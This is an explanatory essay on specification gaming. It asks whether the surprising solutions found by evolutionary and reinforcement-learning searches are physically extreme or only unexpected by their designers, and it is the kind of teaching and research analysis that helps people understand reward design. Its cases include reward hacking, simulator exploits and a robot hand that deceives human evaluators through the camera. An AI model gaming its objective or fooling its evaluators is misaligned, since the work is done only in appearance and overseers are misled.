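# Extreme compared with what? Surprising solutions from evolution and machine learning, and the expectations of their designers

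## What makes a solution extreme, and compared with what?

Engineers and computer scientists often have a program search for a solution instead of working one out by hand. To find a walking gait for a robot or a strategy for a game, they write a program that generates candidates, scores each one and keeps those that score well. This score is called the program's objective. Such programs date back to the 1950s and have produced many useful designs, along with many results that surprised the people who set the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects some of the best-known surprises. In one, a researcher bred simulated creatures for speed over the ground, and the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over.

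Writers on AI risk often call such solutions extreme, and a familiar argument holds that powerful optimizers are dangerous because they select extreme solutions. But falling over is about the most ordinary thing a tall object can do. Whether it counts as extreme depends on what we compare it with, so the argument depends a good deal on the choice of comparison.

### How a search finds a high score

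An evolutionary algorithm imitates breeding. It starts with a population of candidates, each a data structure that serves as a genome. The program tests every candidate and scores it with a formula called a fitness function. It drops the weak candidates, copies the strong ones, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats this for many generations. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, the fitness function for a legged robot might measure how far it walks before it falls, and the algorithm would then breed from the controllers that travelled farthest. A horse breeder selects for speed in much the same way, but also looks at the horse and will notice problems that the stopwatch does not show.

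Reinforcement learning usually trains a single agent through its own trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent gradually adjusts its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, so as to raise the total reward it can expect. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total looks like this:

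G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily later rewards count in the agent's training. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea with a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population and selects among whole candidates, while a reinforcement learner builds up links between situations and the actions that led to reward in them. But Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls reinforcement learning "selectional" in the same way as evolution, because it has to generate alternatives, try them and keep what scores well. He contrasts this with supervised learning, where the program learns from examples labelled with the correct output. A reward only grades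 what happened, and whoever or whatever computes it need not know the right action or even see which actions the agent took. Barto counts this as a key strength, since it lets a program learn things that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

It also means that the designer's picture of a good solution appears nowhere in the process. The designer can influence the search through the score, the range of available candidates or actions, and the environment in which the program tries them. An assumption built into none of these has no effect on the result, however obvious it seems to people.

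This happened among experts in fusion research. A tokamak is a reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. A team working with the Swiss Plasma Center trained a reinforcement learning agent to control the coils, and the agent kept the plasma stable, which the plasma physicists had doubted was possible. But it did so partly with coils that serve a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, explained that a human engineer, knowing the mechanics, would never have used those coils, but the controller lacked this knowledge. The physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team removed those coils from the agent's set of actions, retrained it from scratch, and got a controller that worked without the strain.

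Something similar happened in NetHack, an old dungeon game whose real goal is so hard to reach that researchers train agents on the game's running score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". This explanation is harder to apply to language models, which were trained on a lot of text about what people usually want, but the same collection includes cases in which they too exploited their scores.

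This kind of result is usually called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their lead example is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Stacking raises that face by the height of the blue block, while flipping raises it by the height of the red block itself. If the blocks are about the same size, both solutions earn about the same reward, and flipping is much easier.

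Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking". In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out that some people restrict that term to what happens during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a scoring rule, during training or after. They define specification gaming as an action that scores highly and that the developers or users did not intend. Neither condition mentions size, force or quantity, so a solution can meet both and be as physically unremarkable as an upside-down block.

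### Three meanings of "extreme"

People can call a solution extreme for at least three reasons. To distinguish them, let S be the set of all candidates a search could return, and F(x) the score of a candidate x.

A solution x is extreme in score if F(x) is at or near the highest value F takes on S. Every successful search returns solutions of this kind, including unremarkable ones, so an extreme score alone is no reason for alarm.

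A solution is extreme in a measurable quantity, such as mass, speed, force or number of copies, if its value is at or near the limit of what is possible. The quantity may or may not be part of the score.

A solution is extreme relative to expectations if it lies outside the intended class, the set of solutions the designer had in mind when writing the objective. Designers rarely write this set down, and often discover its limits only when a result falls outside it. A softer version of the definition replaces the set with a probability distribution, so that a solution is more extreme the less likely the designer would have thought it.

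The standard example for distinguishing these comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. It is the main example in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 transcript of a talk by Nate Soares, who then ran the institute. In his version, Mickey writes a program with a modest objective that equals 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. If four buckets fill the cauldron, carrying four buckets and stopping scores 1. Flooding the whole workshop also fills the cauldron and scores 1, though it uses an enormous amount of water and is plainly not what Mickey had in mind.

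If the program instead measured fullness with a float that rises with the water, a broom could wedge the float up with a stick and carry no water.

| What the broom does | Score | Water moved | In the intended class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries four buckets and stops | 1 | Four buckets | Yes |
| Pours until the workshop floods | 1 | Thousands of buckets | No |
| Wedges the float up with a stick | 1 | None | No |

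The stick is as far from what Mickey wanted as the flood is, arguably farther, since the flood at least fills the cauldron. But the stick is physically mundane, because it involves an ordinary action, ordinary amounts of matter and energy, and hardly any side effects. A solution can also be extreme in a quantity and still be exactly what was expected, as when an engineer asks for the lightest bracket that will bear a given load and gets a very light bracket.

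"None" in the table is also a limit, the lowest amount of water anyone can move, so the stick could still be called extreme in a quantity. With enough variables to choose from, almost any solution will be at the limit of one of them. Calling a solution extreme means something only if people had reason to care about the variable before they saw the result.

Soares gives two reasons why the broom would prefer the flood even though both plans score 1. First, Mickey's objective leaves out nearly everything else he cares about. Soares writes out a fuller version, partly as a joke, with −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed and +0.2 if it's funny. Second, the broom cannot be certain of success, so its program maximizes the expected score, which is just the probability that the cauldron is full, since the score is either 1 or 0. Four buckets might give a probability of 99.9%,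 since the cauldron could leak, or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. More water, or more brooms as a reserve, might raise this to 99.99%. The gain is only 0.0009, but Mickey's objective doesn't penalize using water, so the broom keeps pouring, which can put thousands of extra buckets of water on the floor.

If Mickey's objective had rewarded each bucket, the score would have risen with the amount of water, and anyone who had read the formula would have expected the flood. The binary version is more instructive because it looks so limited. Soares quotes a general statement of the problem from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, Russell writes, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Russell's "often" allows for exceptions such as the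 stick, a solution in which the variables that the objective ignores stay about where they were.

### The edge instantiation hypothesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, turned this concern into a general hypothesis. It builds on the simpler idea of an unforeseen maximum. In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky describes a programmer who thinks through the options that come to mind, finds that the best-scoring one is also a good one, and concludes that a machine maximizing the score will choose it. But the machine searches a larger set of options, which includes one that scores higher and that the programmer would not like at all.

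His example is a 2009 exchange with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing the data from its senses. Schmidhuber expected this to lead to science and art, because both find patterns in experience. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could do better with a device that encrypts a monotonous stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. The stream looks random and can't be compressed until the key appears, and then it compresses to almost nothing, so the gain is huge. An unforeseen maximum requires only that the programmer missed an option, so a single device small enough to fit on a desk is already an example, though a strong maximizer might well go on to build a great many.

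Edge instantiation is the further hypothesis that the missed option will lie at an edge of the space of solutions, because that is where most objectives that people might write down or teach to a machine have their maximum. Someone has an ordinary outcome in mind and picks an objective that seems likely to rate that outcome highly, but the top-scoring result is a very unnatural instance of it, or not an instance at all.

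The best-known illustration comes from a reply to Bill Hibbard, who suggested in 2001 giving superintelligent machines a built-in aim of human happiness, which they would recognize from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky asked, in words that Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* quotes, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Suppose the objective is the number of smiling faces, the available matter has mass M, and each face uses mass m. The number of faces is then M/m. Halving the mass of each face doubles the score, so the highest score comes from making the smallest objects that still count as smiling faces. Tininess follows from maximizing the count with a limited supply of matter, even though nobody chose it as a goal.

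Yudkowsky regards extreme solutions as a systematic tendency because a search ranks everything that qualifies as a smile and takes the top case, which in this example is always at the small end. If the only problem were an ambiguous instruction, the machine would in effect pick at random from those cases, and would only sometimes get an odd one by bad luck.

Hibbard thought the scenario absurd. He answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer of human expressions more accurate than any human, which "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. Yudkowsky quotes the reply in *Magical Categories*. Better recognition is a fair answer to the original wording, which was about whether a neural network would put a tiny picture in the same category as a real face. But it does not address the ranking. If the improved recognizer rejects molecular pictures,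 the maximum moves to whatever it still accepts that uses the least matter, and it is hard to be confident that this would be a happy person.

The hypothesis predicts that, in general, if one extreme solution is ruled out, the next-best one will be extreme too. If the broom is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other brooms to carry the water. If it is told to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, the flood still qualifies, so a single maximizing step anywhere in its planning could select it. The smiles and the broom come from reasoning about imagined machines, so they illustrate the hypothesis but are not evidence for it, though it may be right as a prediction about advanced AI.

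The wording of the hypothesis also combines two meanings of "extreme". It describes the edge as a "weird extreme" from our perspective, and Yudkowsky elsewhere summarizes it as the claim that the true maxima will be "strange, weird, and extreme" relative to our own views of which options are preferable. Whether a solution is at an edge of the solution space depends on quantities of the kind M/m expresses, while whether it is weird depends on our perspective. The smiling-faces example gives no reason to separate the two, since the faces are both as small as they can be and nothing like what Hibbard meant. The full statement of the hypothesis does allow that some results we would reject technically meet a description without having a large effect on the world, so that penalizing large effects would not catch every case. Such a penalty would miss the stick under the float, for example.

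### Surprise, and where the cases come from

Lehman and colleagues, who collected real cases, wanted instead to document surprise, which they define as observing an outcome that "significantly differs from expectations". Those expectations may come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. They add that surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. They also warn about hindsight bias. Once someone has explained why a creature fell over, readers tend to feel that they would have predicted it.

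So surprise depends on the designer's expectations and doesn't directly measure any quantity. It is also not quite the same as falling outside the intended class. When a creature topples over for the second time, its designer is no longer surprised, but still does not want it. A designer can also be surprised by an excellent solution. Krakovna and colleagues put the upturned Lego block on the same spectrum as a famous winning move by the Go program AlphaGo, and say they have no objective way to distinguish between the two kinds of solution.

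The 2018 collection, which appeared in a journal in 2020, covers evolutionary algorithms and artificial life. Its organizers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. They sorted these into four groups: fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, searches that exposed bugs in software or hardware, results that exceeded what the experimenter thought possible, and results that resembled something in nature.

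Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, came out in August 2026 and extends the record to machine learning, especially reinforcement learning. It has 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. The scientists involved newly documented 16 of the anecdotes, and the rest come from interviews, papers and blog posts. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. They sort the anecdotes into five groups that overlap somewhat: superhuman play, exploited scores, escapes from the limits of the training environment, the same failures in large models trained on internet data, and surprises in scientific research. Both sets of authors picked their stories for interest, so the collections show what the surprising solutions consisted of but not how often they occur.

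None of the nine headings refers to size, strength or number. This fits the claim tested here, that many of the documented solutions are physically ordinary and extreme only compared with the class of solutions the designer had in mind. The claim would be in doubt if a closer look showed that in most cases the search had driven some important variable to its limit, or if that class proved too vague to place anything inside or outside it. If the claim holds up, these stories are good evidence that designers leave things out of their objectives, and much weaker evidence that optimizers push the physical world to extremes.

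## What did the agents that paused, circled and fell over actually do?

We can start checking this claim with five of the most retold cases: a program that paused Tetris, a boat that circled a lagoon, a Pokémon player that stayed near some flowers, a robot hand that hovered in front of a camera, and creatures that toppled over. All five departed from what their designers had in mind. To see whether they were extreme in any other way, we can ask whether a bystander who didn't know the task would find the same behavior remarkable. This test isn't neutral, because a bystander has expectations too, but they are about how objects and players generally behave rather than what someone hoped a particular program would do.

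### Pausing Tetris

The Tetris pause comes from software that Tom Murphy, a computer scientist, wrote to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console, without being told anything about the particular game. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes two programs. The first infers what counts as progress from a short recording of a person playing, and the second searches for button presses that produce more of it. The software is real, and Murphy ran it on seven games, although the paper came out on April Fools' Day at a conference for joke research.

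The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. Games store things there such as the score, the level and the player's position. The first program reads all 2,048 numbers at every frame of the recording, about 60 times a second, and ignores the picture and the sound. It assumes that winning always means some number goes up.

Single bytes are not quite enough for this. In Super Mario Bros. the level after World 1-4 is World 2-1, so the second number drops from 4 to 1 even though the player has advanced. The program therefore looks for ordered lists of bytes, and compares them as a dictionary compares words, by the first entry in which they differ:

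(1, 2) < (1, 4) < (2, 1)

It builds 50 orderings that never go down over the whole recording, 30 more from tenths of the recording, and others from evenly spaced frames. To weight each ordering, it ranks all the values the ordering took during the recording, converts each rank into a fraction between 0 and 1, and subtracts the starting fraction from the final one. An ordering that climbs from the bottom to the top gets a weight close to 1, and one that finishes lower than it began gets 0.

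The program's objective doesn't include losing, and nobody tells the program which bytes matter. The bytes it selects often include the score, but they also include clocks, such as the frame counter and music pointer that many games keep, which rise whatever the player does. Murphy found what appeared to be frame counters among the orderings learned from Tetris, rising smoothly from the start of the recording to the end.

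The second program plays the game in an emulator, which is software that imitates the console. An emulator can save the complete state of a game and return to it later, and the same button presses from the same state always have the same result. This allows the program to try something, record how it turns out and go back. Murphy first had it simply take whichever input raised the objective most on the next frame, and Mario twitched on the spot. The version that worked keeps 40 "futures", which are sequences of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds of play. It assembles them mostly from ten-frame snippets of what the person pressed, and then repeats four steps:

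1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as candidates for the next move.
2. For each candidate, it restores the saved state, plays those ten frames, and then plays out all 40 futures from there.
3. It compares the memory at the end of each future with the memory at the start, and adds up the gains from the futures in which the objective rose.
4. It commits to the candidate with the highest total, drops the futures that did worst, and makes new ones.

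In outline, the score of a candidate c is

score(c) = Σ max(0, Δ(c, f))

where the sum runs over the 40 futures f, and Δ(c, f) is the weight of the orderings that rose minus the weight of those that fell. Bad futures count as zero here, because the program can always choose not to follow them. With this look-ahead Mario jumped cleanly over enemies, though 16 seconds of play took about an hour to compute.

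In Tetris, Murphy's program stacked pieces without packing them, probably because landing a piece earns a few points, and it never completed a line. When the stack had nearly reached the top, the program paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused. It was able to pause because Murphy had to press Start to get through the menus in his recording, so the available snippets included Start, which pauses the game during play.

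Murphy explains similar pauses in another game, Bubble Bobble, this way: a paused state probably looks like modest progress, since bytes such as the music pointer keep advancing. The same explanation fits Tetris. Near the end, any candidate that lets the game run leads to game over in every future, where the score stops rising and the game presumably resets many of the bytes that had been climbing. A candidate that includes Start stops the falling piece but not the counters. Any future without a second press of Start then finishes several seconds later with the board intact and the counters higher, so the candidate scores a small gain. Ten frames later the program compares its options again and stays paused, because unpausing still leads to game over.

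The program that paused Tetris did not avoid losing when a loss set it back only a little. At the start of World 1-3, it made Mario jump straight into a pit. Murphy explains that lives were not in the objective and that the restart set Mario back by only one screen. This doesn't fit the way people often tell the Tetris story, as if someone had asked the program not to lose and pausing was a nearly perfect answer. In Bubble Bobble, the program once paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until a promising future turned up at random, then unpaused and killed three monsters. Tetris seems to have been the same kind of wait, except that with a full board nothing promising could turn up. Pausing beat the alternatives because a few clocks kept running during the pause.

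Murphy had hoped for novel play, so his intended class was loose, and he called the program's poor Tetris unsurprising. Pausing for good still falls outside that class, because a paused game is not being played. ("The only winning move is not to play," he writes.) The bystander would see a clumsy game of Tetris and then a pause screen, which is a common sight because people often pause games when they are interrupted. Nothing accumulated during the pause except the values of some counters, though its length could be called extreme, since it lasted for the rest of the run.

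### Circling a lagoon and watching the flowers

OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's own score as the reward. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Their intended class of behavior was races, driven well or badly.

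The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle, timing its laps to hit the targets as they came back. While doing this, it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

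Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that the course has 40 targets of equal value and takes two minutes to finish, while a lap of the lagoon takes 7.5 seconds and hits three targets. In two minutes the racer hits 40 targets and the circling boat hits 48. The racer then crosses the line and stops scoring, while the circling boat can continue for as long as the run lasts. Racing would have scored more if the targets had reappeared more slowly or the lagoon had been wider. Dharna and colleagues say that in the real game, too, the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the layout had been somewhat different.

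A well-known retelling by Krakovna and colleagues changes the objective by presenting the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add to guide an agent towards the real goal. In OpenAI's own account, the reward included no separate goal of finishing the race, so the agent did not give up a win for points. The game's makers designed the score, and they could rely on human players to understand what a race is.

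Our bystander would probably take the circling for an attempt at a high score, which it was. The fires and collisions were mundane by the rules of CoastRunners, where they are ordinary events and evidently didn't lower the agent's score enough to matter. The same behavior might not be mundane in a real boat with the same objective, because a burning boat that kept ramming others would attract a good deal of attention. The number of laps had no natural limit, but the score was only a fifth above what people get by playing normally.

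Renewable rewards have caused the same problem elsewhere. In a set of combat tasks based on the strategy game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields. The shields of one army, the Protoss, regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that instead of killing these units when they could, the agents let the shields regenerate and then damaged them again.

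The Pokémon agent also found a renewable reward, though its objective did not involve points. Pokémon Red is a Game Boy game in which the player travels between towns, catches creatures and trains them for battle. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it achieves anything the game counts as a success, so the programmer Peter Whidden began by rewarding it for new sights. In the account that Dharna and colleagues print, Whidden explains that the program stored shrunken screenshots and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none matched within a set threshold, the agent got a reward and the program stored the new screenshot.

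Whidden wanted the agent to explore the map, and it soon found its way out of the starting room. Then it got stuck in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers are animated and other characters walk about. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* mentions only the water, but in Whidden's account the water, flowers and characters together gave the agent a steady supply of reward.

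When several things move on the screen at once, the number of possible screens multiplies. Suppose the water and flowers together cycle through 8 pictures, and two characters wander over the same 15 squares without ever sharing one. Then there are 8 × 15 × 14 = 1,680 possible screens, and the agent can see many of them without going anywhere. How many count as new depends on the threshold, and raising it was enough to get the agent moving again. Before that change, the agent could also have found new screens in the next town, but only after a long walk in the right direction.

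Hanging around near a pond is among the least remarkable things a game character does in this literature, and not everyone would have been surprised by it. Researchers who study machine curiosity call this pattern the "noisy TV" problem, after the idea that an agent rewarded for novelty would never leave a television showing random static. OpenAI, writing about agents that earn reward when they fail to predict what they will observe next, describes such an agent as "attracted to the unpredictable". A specialist who knew this and looked at Whidden's objective might well have guessed what would happen. The same behaviour can therefore be extreme relative to one person's expectations and fairly typical relative to another's.

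Designers can also come to expect such behavior within a few years. *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes experiments with the reward in which agents again exploited particular signals. *PokeRL* (2026) then presents an agent for the opening of the game, and the agent's designers had prepared for endless loops and repeated button presses.

Whidden's agent also apparently bought a Pokémon called Magikarp more than 10,000 times, a large total but fewer than one for every two training sessions. Whidden had added a reward for the combined level of the agent's Pokémon, and Magikarp, which a character sells early in the game, adds five levels at once, though it is overpriced and nearly useless. GamesRadar gives the total training as 50,000 hours, in sessions of two hours of game time, which makes about 25,000 sessions.

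### Hovering in front of the camera

The objectives so far were formulas that someone wrote by hand or, in Murphy's case, had a program derive from the game's memory. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, that uses human judgement instead. A person watches two short video clips of an agent and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The program fits a reward function to these choices and trains the agent on it by reinforcement learning. It then shows the person more pairs of clips, selecting those for which it is least certain of the answer. About 900 answers, which took the person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The backflip was more elegant than one trained with a reward function that the team had spent two hours writing by hand.

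A person who sees a boat going in circles can prefer the other clip, but can judge only what the video shows. In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved between the camera and the object so that it appeared on screen to be holding the object.

A single camera records the direction of each object but not its distance. A hand anywhere on the straight line from the lens to the object covers the object in the picture, and without other depth cues the viewer can't tell how far apart they are. The learned reward came from judgements of such pictures, so it had little basis for distinguishing a hand in front of the object from a hand around it. OpenAI does not give scores for the two solutions, so hovering may only have scored as well as a real grasp, just as the flipped Lego block scored about as well as a stacked one. In that case, the agent would have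 learned to hover because moving the hand onto that line is much easier than closing the fingers on something. The team dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

OpenAI writes of policies that "trick the evaluators", and other accounts say the agents fooled or deceived them. These words accurately describe the effect on the evaluators, but not necessarily what happened inside the agent. Training strengthened the movements that earned approval, which is enough to produce the result whether or not anything in the network represented a person looking at a screen.

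Someone standing next to a real robot that did this would see a hand stop in mid-air near a ball, perhaps waiting for its next instruction, while someone watching only the screen would see a robot holding a ball. Neither would notice anything odd. The behaviour looks strange only to someone who knows about both views and knows that the task was to grasp. The hand used no unusual force, touched nothing and changed nothing in the scene except its own position.

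### Falling over

The creatures that fell over are older than all of these. In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, published work on creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks that applied torques at the joints. An evolutionary algorithm bred their bodies and networks together. According to Lehman and colleagues, the first attempts to evolve movement on land defined a creature's fitness as its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motions, but the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they moved by falling over. Some then somersaulted, which carried them further.

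A simple model shows why this scored well. It is only an illustration and leaves out most of what Sims's simulator did. Take a rigid, uniform body of height h metres that stands upright and topples without slipping. Its centre starts h/2 above the ground and ends up lying about h/2 to one side. Over ten seconds this gives

average speed ≈ (h/2) / 10 = h/20 metres per second

Over ten seconds, a body 2 metres tall that falls over averages 0.1 metres per second, and one 10 metres tall averages 0.5. A creature that walked at 0.5 metres per second the whole time would only match the 10-metre body, and it would need limbs and a controller that could keep it balanced. If the falling body has enough momentum to swing up over its far end and come down flat again, its centre travels 3h/2 in total, where h is its height. This triples the score, so selection would favour somersaults.

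Most early creatures in such a search have little control over their movement, but all of them can fall, so a slightly taller creature gets slightly higher fitness without any new skill. Larger bodies were also at a disadvantage when walking, because in Sims's simulation the strength of a joint depended on the cross-section of the parts it joined, while weight depended on volume. Doubling every length makes a creature four times as strong but eight times as heavy, which hinders walking but not falling.

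Two features of the test favoured falling. One was the starting position. Every trial began with the body upright, which gave a tall body a lot of potential energy that it had done no work to gain. Sims dealt with this by letting the bodies settle before measuring their speed. The other was the short lifetime, because a body can fall from its full height only once, while a walker keeps going. If the test had lasted a minute, the walker at 0.5 metres per second would have covered 30 metres, and a body would have had to be 60 metres tall to match it with a single fall.

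The fall itself would not surprise a bystander, but selection increased the body's height, a measurable quantity that was not part of the score. In the model, more height always helps as long as the body reaches the ground within ten seconds. A uniform pole that starts with a five-degree lean can be about 110 metres tall and still land in time, and a pole of that height would surprise a bystander. Increasing h/20 far enough therefore produces an object of absurd proportions, as increasing M/m does for the smiling faces.

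Lehman and colleagues call Sims's creatures tall but don't give any heights, so it is hard to tell how extreme their height was. Height also seems less important to the surprise than the falling. A creature that evolved long legs and ran on them might have been just as tall, and Sims would presumably have been pleased. So this case belongs partly in both categories, because falling is an ordinary act outside the class of behaviour Sims intended, while the creature's body had moved some way towards an extreme. The fall obeyed the mechanics that Sims meant to simulate, unlike the motion of some of his swimming creatures, which gained speed from errors in the simulator.

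## What happens when a search finds physics the designer did not model?

Sims's swimming creatures moved through water simulated by a few formulas. If the program overestimated how fast a flipper was moving, the creature kept the extra speed, because nothing outside the program could correct the error. Several famous surprises came about this way. They are harder to call physically mundane than a paused game is, because a bystander who saw the same thing in a real pool or on a real floor would be astonished.

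### How a simulator creates energy

Real objects move continuously. A physics engine, the part of a simulator that computes motion, advances in separate time steps, each perhaps a hundredth of a second long. In a typical time step it goes through this routine:

1. It adds up the forces on every body, such as gravity, drag and the pull of the joints.
2. It uses the forces to update each body's velocity, and the velocity to update its position.
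3. It checks whether any bodies now overlap, and pushes them apart if they do.

False energy can enter during the update, because the engine treats forces and velocities as constant for the whole time step, when in reality they would keep changing. It can also enter through the collision check, because two bodies may already overlap deeply when the check runs.

The simplest updating rule is the explicit Euler method, which takes the velocity and the force at the start of a time step and applies them unchanged until the end. Its standard test case is a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring. Let x be the distance of the weight from its resting point, v its velocity and Δt the length of a time step. Let ω measure how fast the spring oscillates, so that a full cycle takes 2π/ω seconds. The spring gives the weight an acceleration of −ω²x, and one Euler step produces

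new x = x + vΔt

new v = v − ω²xΔt

The energy of the weight, per kilogram, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and on a real frictionless spring it never changes. In the simulation it becomes

new E = ½[(v − ω²xΔt)² + ω²(x + vΔt)²]

When we multiply out the squares, the two terms that contain xv cancel, which leaves

new E = E × (1 + (ωΔt)²)

This factor is greater than 1 whatever the weight's position and speed, so the spring gains energy at every step. If ωΔt is 0.1, a cycle takes about 63 steps and the energy grows by 1 percent per step. Since 1.01¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7, the energy nearly triples in 100 steps, or just over a cycle and a half.

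Fast movements gain far more energy than slow ones. Over ten simulated seconds, in steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that takes about six seconds per cycle ends up with 10 percent more energy than it started with. A weight that bounces ten times as fast ends up with about 21,000 times its starting energy.

### Twitching swimmers and self-colliding jumpers

According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. But some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

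The spring example suggests why small, quick parts were useful. A light part takes less force to move back and forth, so it can move faster, which raises ω while Δt stays the same. The engine then gives the part more speed than the joint did, and the part pushes against the simulated water and moves the rest of the body. The spring is a simplified substitute for Sims's code, which simulated jointed bodies and drag and may have gained energy in ways this formula doesn't cover.

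A search that works by small improvements can also find this kind of error easily. Every movement produces a tiny amount of it, so twitching slightly faster probably helped slightly, just as being slightly taller helped the creatures that fell over. The system that Sims eventually published used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and shortens the time step when the error gets too large.

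The jumping creatures benefited from a fault in how the simulator handled collisions. When two corners of a creature's own body touched in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. In reality, two parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite force, so knocking your knees together doesn't lift you off the floor. After Sims fixed these faults, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

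Later researchers could buy a physics engine instead of writing one, but the problem remained. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures*, Taylor and Massey describe how they rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial engine, generally using time steps of 0.05 seconds. They tried to limit the forces at the joints, but some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve. Errors accumulated until the creature "exploded", its parts flying off in random directions.

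Shorter steps would have made the simulation more stable but slower, and a typical run already took a PC four to eight hours. So Taylor and Massey had their program count the engine's warnings, check for very high velocities, and abandon the creatures responsible. All the engines they had used were unstable in some situations, and they thought an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably run into such weaknesses.

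### Robots that drifted across the floor

The collision check was also the weak point in a simulator for soft robots. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved robots made of small cubes, up to 1,000 in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Two kinds of cube acted as muscle, swelling and shrinking by 20 percent in volume at opposite times, and two other kinds, one soft and one stiff, acted as supporting tissue. The evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 30 robots for 1,000 generations and scored each robot by how far its centre of mass moved over ten muscle cycles. Some of the evolved robots galloped a bit like dogs, and others moved like inchworms.

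Lehman and colleagues report experiments with this kind of robot in which the simulator saved computing time by estimating the longest time step it could use for each creature. It treated creatures with many cells as less stable and gave them short time steps, while creatures with few cells got long ones. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long time steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out of the ground, which made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor.

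We can estimate how much a long time step is worth by treating the ground as a stiff spring. Suppose a cell of mass m comes down at speed v and reaches the surface just after a check. By the next check it is vΔt below the surface, and has met no resistance on the way. If the engine now pushes it out like a spring of stiffness k, the cell gains ½k(vΔt)² of energy that it never spent going down. Dividing this by its original energy of motion, ½mv², gives

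free energy / original energy = (k/m)Δt²

For a weight on a spring, k/m equals ω², so the ratio is (ωΔt)², the same as the gain per step in the Euler method. Doubling the time step quadruples the spurious energy. The real simulator may have calculated the push differently, but any rule that pushes harder at greater depth will favour a creature with long time steps.

Selection did drive a measurable variable towards its limit here, since the robots ended up with about as few cells as they could. But nobody would have thought a small robot alarming beforehand, and the number of cells mattered only because it controlled the time step. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size, and adjusted the calculation of the time step. (Cheney and colleagues also describe a common gait called the Jitter, but that is a different movement, in which a long robot bounces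 its back end up and down.)

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used reinforcement learning to train two teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated area with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each time step the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and neither team received rewards, which gave the hiders a head start. The agents could move about, grab objects and lock them in place, but they received no direct reward for using objects.

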